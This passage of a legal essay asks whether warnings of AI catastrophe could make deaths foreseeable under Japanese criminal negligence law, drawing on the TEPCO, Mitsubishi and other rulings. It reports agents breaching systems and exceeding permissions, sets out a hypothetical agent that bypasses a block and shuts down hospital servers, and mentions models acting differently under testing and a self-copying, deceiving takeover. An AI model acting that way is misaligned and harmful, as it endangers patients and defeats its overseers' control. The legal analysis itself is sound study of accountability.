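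Tucker and colleagues object to the UN panel's description of the breach. In their view, the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving its agents a fixed goal, closing off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing the rules weakly. They think that words like "cheating" and "sacrifice" attribute human motives to text that a model produces because it is plausible, and draw attention away from the people who built and deployed the system. They would rely on corporate liability, which does not require anyone to accept a contested theory about extinction.

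They are right that an agent's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it acted, but their account changes who is to blame more than how dangerous the agents are. If harmful shortcuts follow logically from a certain way of running agents, a company that keeps running them that way has been warned to expect such shortcuts. The panel also acknowledged that goal-directed behaviour results from companies' choices about training, access and controls.

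Other critics concentrate on how vague the warnings are. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a formula that risk analysts use:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a nuclear plant on the coast, the hazard is a wave of a certain height, the exposure is the people living nearby, and the vulnerability depends on where the pumps and generators are. In warnings of extinction, the exposure is everyone, but Benthall objects that the hazard is given only as "AI", which is too imprecise. He also points out that the latest warnings came as AI companies were preparing to go public. Shendruk adds that extinction probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them.

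The complaint about vagueness is fair for the one-sentence statements and for a bare percentage, but less so for the biosecurity forecasts, which named a hazard and estimated how much AI added to it. A commercial motive is a reason to check what a company says about its own products, but it cannot explain the views of Hinton or of most of the UN panel. A company that talks up its models' power may also want to play down any danger that would delay a release, so its published risk reports need to be checked for both exaggeration and understatement.

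The sceptics and the international panels disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, since neither group claims to know the probability of catastrophe. Christiano and Anthropic's alignment head disagree much more with both groups because they think the danger is large and near.

### What governments have done

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. It set up an AI policy headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and may give companies guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines. The dangers it lists are the use of AI for crime, leaks of personal information, breaches of copyright, and other harm to people's rights and peaceful lives. It does not mention mass death or loss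 of control over AI.

The Act also required the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, and the government did so in December 2025. They are voluntary, like the guidelines for business that the economy and communications ministries issued in 2024. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, develops ways to test AI systems but does not license or regulate them. The ten headings in its 2024 guide to evaluating safety include harmful output, security and high-risk or unintended use, but not loss of human control. Japan helped to produce the international warnings by nominating an adviser to the safety report, but it has not written their most serious scenarios into its own rules.

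California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to a million dollars. The legislature imposed these duties without deciding how likely any of these events was.

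The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a term that covers large-scale harm, and to report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, as well as problems in keeping AI under control.

*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had Anthropic restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and released the model to the public on 9 July. In both cases officials acted on what specific models could do, while scientists still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

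## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe could meet the Japanese standard

No Japanese court has decided whether a warning of AI catastrophe can make deaths foreseeable, and no scholar appears to have applied the TEPCO rulings to AI. Any answer must therefore be inferred from those rulings and from cases about cars, trucks and water heaters. A general warning that AI could kill everyone would almost certainly be too weak to support a conviction. A warning that a particular system keeps breaking its limits might be enough, because it can have better evidence behind it than the long-term assessment did.

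### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Imai (2024), an outline of negligence cases for a Japanese government panel on self-driving cars, divides criminal negligence into a failure to take the necessary care, a death or injury, and a causal link between the two. Each element excludes much of what people fear from AI.

Article 211 applies only when someone has been injured or killed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal alarmed experts, but no account of either breach describes an injury. Courts also could not apply the article after human extinction, because nobody would be left to hold a trial. It can therefore apply only to disasters that injure or kill people but leave the courts working.

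The defendants must also be people, because Article 211 does not punish companies. Hihara (2022), in *Criminal Law Problems in the Use of AI*, considers two alternatives. The first is to punish the AI system itself. Hihara rejects this, partly because Japanese courts treat an act as something controlled by a will, and partly because the people responsible could use the machine to escape blame. The legal scholar Tatsuhiko Inatani proposed the second, which would hold companies strictly liable for accidents but postpone prosecution if they disclosed what went wrong and fixed it. Japan would need a new system of corporate penalties for that, so for now a prosecutor must find an individual who could have prevented the deaths.

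The prosecutor must then prove that a specific measure would have prevented them. Hihara cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision that an omission causes a death if acting would have averted it "eight or nine times out of ten", an idiom for near certainty. The courts can apply this strictly. In a 2003 case, a speeding driver who had been drinking and was reaching for a dropped phone drove through a flashing red light and hit another car. The Supreme Court doubted that the other driver could have avoided the collision even if he had slowed down as much as the prosecution said he should have.

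Warnings of AI catastrophe face a serious obstacle in meeting the Japanese standard. Christiano's warning of an AI takeover concerned the whole industry. If several companies run systems capable of the same harm, an executive who withdraws one system may not prevent that harm.

### Foreseeing what a machine will do

Most scholarship on AI and criminal negligence is about self-driving cars. Yamashita (2019), in *On Responsibility for Accidents Caused by AI and Robots*, describes the basic difficulty that a machine making "autonomous" choices may act in ways no human could have predicted. Its manufacturer might then argue that nobody could have foreseen a death it caused.

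Hihara rejects that argument. A zookeeper who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot escape blame because nobody can control a tiger. Likewise, people who know that a machine behaves unpredictably have a duty to guard against what it may do. Wei (2024), in *Criminal Attribution of Traffic Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, reaches a similar conclusion about China. A manufacturer who puts an unacceptably dangerous car on the road can be negligent without knowing exactly how an accident would happen, so the manufacturer cannot argue in defence that nobody can interpret the car's algorithm.

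Japanese courts have not required defendants to foresee every step in how harm occurs. After a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel, the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the defendant did not need to foresee how a stray electric current would create a carbonised path. It was enough that the defendant could foresee that a fire might start if current flowed for a long time where it should not.

The Yokohama District Court took a similar approach in a 2020 case about a driver-assistance system. The driver had fallen asleep on an expressway with the system on. When the car in front changed lanes, the system failed to detect a stationary motorcycle and accelerated into it, killing one person and injuring two. The driver did not know how the sensors might fail, but did know that the system could not handle every situation, and the court found the accident foreseeable.

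This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone who sells thousands of self-driving cars can foresee that one will eventually kill somebody. Matsumiya's *Automated Driving and Criminal Law* uses "permitted risk" to mean the level of danger at which society accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. Hihara also worries that negligence would become far too broad if it were enough to foresee that an AI product might do something unforeseeable. In the JR West case, the Supreme Court similarly held that common knowledge about speeding trains did not make managers negligent over one particular curve.

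Earlier accidents can supply what general knowledge lacks. Hihara describes three prosecutions over products that had already hurt people or failed:

- In 2005 the Tokyo District Court held that a manager could have foreseen that a large revolving door would kill or injure someone, because he had received reports of earlier accidents, including one in which a door had trapped a child.
- In 2010 the same court held that executives of the water-heater maker Paloma should have warned customers and inspected or recalled the heaters, even though contractors' rewiring was the direct cause of the accident.
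- In 2012 the Supreme Court held that two Mitsubishi managers should have arranged a recall of truck wheel hubs after several had broken.

The Mitsubishi ruling differs most from the TEPCO rulings. Even without knowing that the hubs were too weak, the managers had a duty to order a thorough investigation, and to start the recall process if a possibility of weakness remained. One justice dissented because worn parts might also have explained the breakages and he wanted stronger scientific proof.

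In the TEPCO case, by contrast, a possibility that remained after study did not oblige the executives to act, and the Tokyo High Court refused to require further enquiries. The difference makes some sense, because the hubs had already broken on the road, the company held the reports, and a recall does not threaten a region's electricity supply. Failures by AI agents are closer to the hub case than to the tsunami case when the same product has failed several times and its maker has the records.

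In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a leather spray whose users had suffered breathing trouble and fluid in the lungs. The company's scientists never found the harmful ingredient, and its directors decided against a recall. The court held that they had a duty to recall the spray, and that the prosecution did not have to identify the ingredient if it could exclude other causes. Hihara thinks the ruling matters for AI, where developers and outside experts may be unable to agree on why a system failed, but warns that judges can exclude only the causes they know about.

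### How AI warnings compare with the long-term assessment

The High Court objected mainly that the assessment had shown only that nobody could rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. General warnings about AI are weaker still. The UN panel's warning that science cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions also shows only that a failure cannot be ruled out, and while the earthquake committee could cite three past earthquakes, no AI system has caused a comparable disaster.

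Warnings about agents that exceed their permissions are better supported, because this has happened in real systems and engineers can try to reproduce it. The High Court would have had much less to object to if small tsunami earthquakes had struck off Fukushima every few months. Cars already provide this kind of evidence. *An Overview of Criminal Law Problems with AI Technology* (Nezu 2021) notes that Japan's transport ministry received 340 reports of trouble with automatic brakes in 2017. In 88 of these cases the brakes did not work properly, and 72 of those failures led to accidents.

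Scientific papers published before harm occurs can also help show that it was foreseeable. In a 1978 decision about a fire in a prefabricated sauna, the Tokyo High Court drew on expert evidence and technical literature, including a 1940 paper on whether heated wood could catch fire. Hihara infers that manufacturers must try to keep up with the relevant science, depending on how widely it is known. In an AI case, a reproducible paper showing how a type of agent escapes its restrictions could be used in the same way, but a paper arguing that superintelligence would probably be hostile could not, because it gives a manufacturer nothing comparable to test.

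One weakness of AI warnings is their issuers' limited confidence in them. The Earthquake Headquarters rated its confidence in its forecast as somewhat low, but it still gave a number. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both declined to give one for loss of control, and a defence lawyer would quote both refusals. Christiano did give figures, but they have no official status.

Scientists who candidly state their doubts make their warnings less useful in court. Judges could reduce this problem by asking what the doubts are about. Engineers who have reproduced a dangerous failure, for example, know that it exists even if they cannot say how often it will happen in practice.

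The two warnings have similar probabilities once expert disagreement is taken into account. Seismologists gave the committee's view an average weight of 0.62, and the committee estimated a 6% chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima within 30 years. Multiplying these gives about 4%, if the opposing view implied no chance. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

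The resemblance is misleading, however. The seismologists agreed about what a tsunami earthquake was and disagreed mainly about where one could occur, whereas the AI researchers were estimating something that had never happened, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Experts agree much more about the narrower claim that AI agents sometimes break rules. Tucker and colleagues, for example, reject the UN panel's explanation of why OpenAI's agents misbehaved but do not deny that they misbehaved.

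Regulators' and competitors' conduct is mixed evidence that the warnings meet the Japanese negligence standard. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention mass death. The government's guidelines for AI businesses are voluntary, but they are becoming the norm in practice, according to Kitahama Partners' *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026). The judges in the TEPCO case looked to official guidelines to decide how safe society expected a reactor to be, and a court could use the AI guidelines in the same way when judging a company that ignored them.

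Some technical standards are more specific. A Japanese standard for personal care robots, published in 2016, requires designers to prevent wrong autonomous decisions from creating unacceptable risks. In its example, a robot fetching a drink may bring coffee instead of water, but not a drink in a cracked cup. However, the standard does not cover software agents. Hihara also fears that courts would widen negligence without limit if they based criminal duties on rules that do not appear in any law.

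Abroad, California and the European Union have passed laws that address catastrophic risks from AI, and several AI companies have added safeguards against using their models to make biological weapons. No comparable group of nuclear operators acted on the 2002 assessment. The laws and safeguards are good evidence that a careful company would test and restrict its systems, but much weaker evidence that it would stop running them, since the companies that added the safeguards still released the models.

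The earthquake at Fukushima was far larger than the committee had predicted, so the warning matched the harm poorly. With AI, the harm could instead be smaller than the one predicted, if scientists warned of extinction and the first disaster was a failed hospital network. A warning of a larger disaster does not automatically cover a smaller one. The test from the electric scalpel case would be hard to meet, because someone who had been warned that "AI may escape our control" could predict little about how a patient in a particular hospital would die.

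A warning that an AI agent with administrator access may switch off machines it was told only to inspect fits the standard much better. Under the Ikoma ruling, the exact fault would not matter much. Hihara also cites the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on a gas explosion at a hot spring in Shibuya for the view that a long and unusual chain of events can be foreseeable if each link is foreseeable in fairly general terms.

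The defendant's knowledge would often be easier to prove than in the TEPCO case. Katsumata had heard only a passing remark about a 14-metre tsunami, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction. Their signatures would prove little about what they knew of a particular system, but AI companies also have test results and records of what their agents did. In the product cases Hihara describes, having received reports of earlier accidents counted against the defendants. This may not hold for a Japanese company that rents a model from a foreign developer, because the developer may have seen failures that the company never hears about.

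### A hypothetical: an agent shuts down hospital systems

Suppose a Japanese company runs an AI agent that maintains the computer networks of 40 hospitals. The agent installs security updates and repairs faults, and it can change the settings of any machine without human approval. One night, while trying to clear a fault, it bypasses a block and shuts down the servers that carry drug orders and alarms from patient monitors. The backup servers, which it also manages, fail too. Sixty patients die before the staff restore the systems. Prosecutors charge the head of the division, who had decided what the agent could access.

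They could argue that the division head should have either withdrawn the agent or restricted its access so that a person had to approve any change to equipment that patients' lives depended on. Withdrawing the agent would have left the hospitals without prompt security updates for months while they hired technicians, exposing them to criminal hackers. Restricting its access would have taken two weeks and required a few extra staff on each shift.

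Now suppose that one of three warnings had reached the division head a year earlier:

- An open letter, signed by thousands of scientists, says that AI could cause a catastrophe.
- An international panel reports that agents with wide access could disable hospital networks, but has low confidence that this will happen.
- The health ministry sends a notice about this agent. It has shut down machines without permission at six clinics, and engineers made it do so again in 6 of 20 trials on a copy of a hospital network. The ministry asks the company to investigate and report back.

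The table gives the likely results, assuming that prosecutors could prove the measure would have worked. "Realistic possibility" refers to the test the acquitting courts used, and "presumption" refers to the appointed attorneys' presumption that an official expert assessment is reliable.

| Warning | Realistic possibility: withdraw | Realistic possibility: restrict | Presumption: withdraw | Presumption: restrict | Kusano's duty to report |
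|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable | Does not apply | Does not apply | None |
| Panel report | Not foreseeable | Doubtful | Unlikely to be enough | Arguable | Weak, unless the company's own tests confirm it |
| Ministry notice | Foreseeable if restrictions could not contain the fault | Probably foreseeable | Probably enough until the fault is fixed | Probably enough | Strong |

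The open letter is the easiest case because it does not mention hospitals or specify what the division head should restrict, and it is not an official assessment. The division head would also have nothing to report, since the government can read the letter too. The division head might still be guilty, because any competent hospital technician knows that software fails and that no single program should control both the monitors and their backups. If that knowledge was enough to require a person's approval, as the Yokohama driver's general knowledge was enough to require staying awake, the prosecution would not need the letter.

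The panel report most resembles the 2002 assessment, and the result should be the same if the question is whether the company had to withdraw the agent. Hospitals need the agent's security updates much as TEPCO's customers needed electricity, so a court would want strong grounds before requiring a withdrawal. The panel also has less official standing in Japan than the Earthquake Headquarters. Even if a court extended the presumption of reliability to the panel, the panel's low confidence could be the special circumstance that defeats the presumption.

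Restricting access is a harder case to decide. If less burdensome measures require weaker grounds, a plausible path to many deaths might be enough to justify two weeks' work. But the Supreme Court applied the realistic-possibility test to a charge about protective measures in general, not only about a shutdown. If every negligence charge requires at least a realistic possibility, low confidence in the panel's report would probably lead to an acquittal here too.

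Kusano's duty would be hard to establish from the panel report alone, because the company has received no instruction from a regulator and made no calculation of its own. If it tested the agent after reading the report and the agent shut down a copy of a hospital network, the case for telling the ministry would be much stronger. An unscrupulous company might therefore prefer not to test. The Mitsubishi ruling discourages this once real failures have occurred, because it required the managers to investigate. But the High Court's refusal to require more enquiries from TEPCO would help a company that had received only a disputed theory.

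With the ministry's notice, the prosecution has earlier failures of the same system, a recent demonstration and an official request to deal with the problem, none of which the appointed attorneys had. A court could find a realistic possibility of deaths without deciding who is right about superintelligence. It would probably expect the company to restrict access at once, and to withdraw the agent only if no restriction would be reliable. The presumption of reliability adds little here, although it would allow the defence to argue that a later version had fixed the fault.

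The prosecution would still have to prove that the restriction would have stopped the agent. Because the agent had already got around one block, telling it not to touch the monitors might have achieved nothing, and prosecutors would have the same trouble they had in proving that TEPCO's hypothetical sea wall would have worked. They could argue far more convincingly for removing the agent's passwords for those machines, because that does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

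If the company had seen ten more shutdowns and kept them from the ministry, this would be a serious breach under Kusano's reasoning. But in his account, a report could have prevented the disaster only because the minister could order protective work. The AI Promotion Act gives the government no such power. Unless another law gave the ministry power over the agent, prosecutors would have to show that the company would have followed non-binding advice.

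They might do better to argue that the company had a duty to tell the hospitals, which could have cut off the agent's access the same day. The Shibuya case supports such a duty. An engineer had designed the equipment that vented gas from the hot spring, and had changed the instructions for its valves so that regular draining became necessary. According to Hihara, the Supreme Court held that the engineer should have made sure the company responsible for the building knew about the draining and why it mattered. A duty to inform the hospitals would also avoid the hardest question in Kusano's theory, which is what the government would have done.

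### Compensation for the families

The families could sue whether or not anyone had committed a crime. The Product Liability Act would probably not help them, because software alone is not a "product" under it, according to the legal guide Legal 500. A medical device with built-in AI software is a product, but the agent in this example runs on the hospitals' servers. The Act also contains no presumption that a product was defective or that a defect caused the harm.

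The families would therefore have to prove ordinary negligence or rely on the contracts with the hospitals. They could also sue the company's officers personally under the Companies Act, but only for bad faith or gross negligence. European law is more favourable to victims because the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, as METI, Japan's economy ministry, notes in its 2026 guidance.

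A civil judgment against the company would not settle the criminal case. A court could hold the company liable because several departments together failed to act on the notice, without finding that the division head personally could have foreseen the deaths. Maeda accepted a similar difference between the civil and criminal results in the TEPCO litigation.

### Whether repeated failures are enough

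The best argument that AI warnings could meet the standard is that people can gather more evidence before anyone dies. Six shutdowns in 20 trials suggest a failure rate of 30% under the test conditions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. If the engineers ran 200 trials, which they could do in a week, and saw 60 shutdowns, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. Seismologists would have to wait 133 years on average to observe one more tsunami earthquake along the Japan Trench.

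The measures can also impose little burden. TEPCO's executives would have had to close a power station, or at least build defences over several years, while an AI company can often remove one permission or require one person's approval. The High Court held that a shutdown needs fairly strong grounds. Accepting weaker grounds for a small restriction would be consistent with that, especially if the company's own records supported the warning.

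Test results are weaker evidence than they look, however. A laboratory copy of a network may leave out an alarm that would have alerted a technician, and models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, so a system may behave better or worse in a real hospital than in a test. Companies also replace their models every few months, and a failure in one version may be impossible to reproduce in the next, whereas the sea floor off Fukushima was the same in 2011 as in 2002. A court would want tests of the version that caused the deaths, or a reason to think that the fault was still present after the update.

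The best argument against a conviction is that even a well-documented small failure does not show how a catastrophe would happen. After an agent has shut down six clinics' machines, a shutdown at a hospital is foreseeable, but that does not mean anyone could foresee an agent copying itself to thousands of computers, deceiving the people trying to stop it and cutting off a country's power. Nobody has seen that whole sequence, and experts disagree about whether it could happen. To convict someone for it, a court would need to move much closer to the apprehension theory, which Japanese courts have generally rejected.

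Hindsight makes this objection stronger. Scientists, companies and campaigners have described so many possible AI disasters that one of their warnings will probably resemble whatever eventually happens, and after the deaths that warning will look accurate. A fair court would ask whether the defendant could have picked it out from the others beforehand. An executive who received a hundred predictions of different disasters would have had no obvious reason to act on the one that came true.

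That is a good answer to a charge based on an open letter or a panel's list of scenarios, but not to one based on the ministry's notice. The notice would have stood out at the time because it concerned the company's own agent and a failure that engineers had reproduced. Disagreement about AI catastrophe in general should not protect the defendant here, just as the Mitsubishi managers did not need a general theory of metal fatigue to know that their hubs kept breaking.

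Public attitudes could also change the standard for negligence. Maeda describes how Japanese scholars narrowed negligence after the Second World War because cars and other new technology were so useful, then widened it again in response to industrial pollution. The law might likewise treat AI leniently while its benefits are new and more strictly after a disaster. Even then, prosecutors would find it easier to convict someone over the second disaster of a given kind than over the first, because no earlier accidents would have made the first foreseeable.
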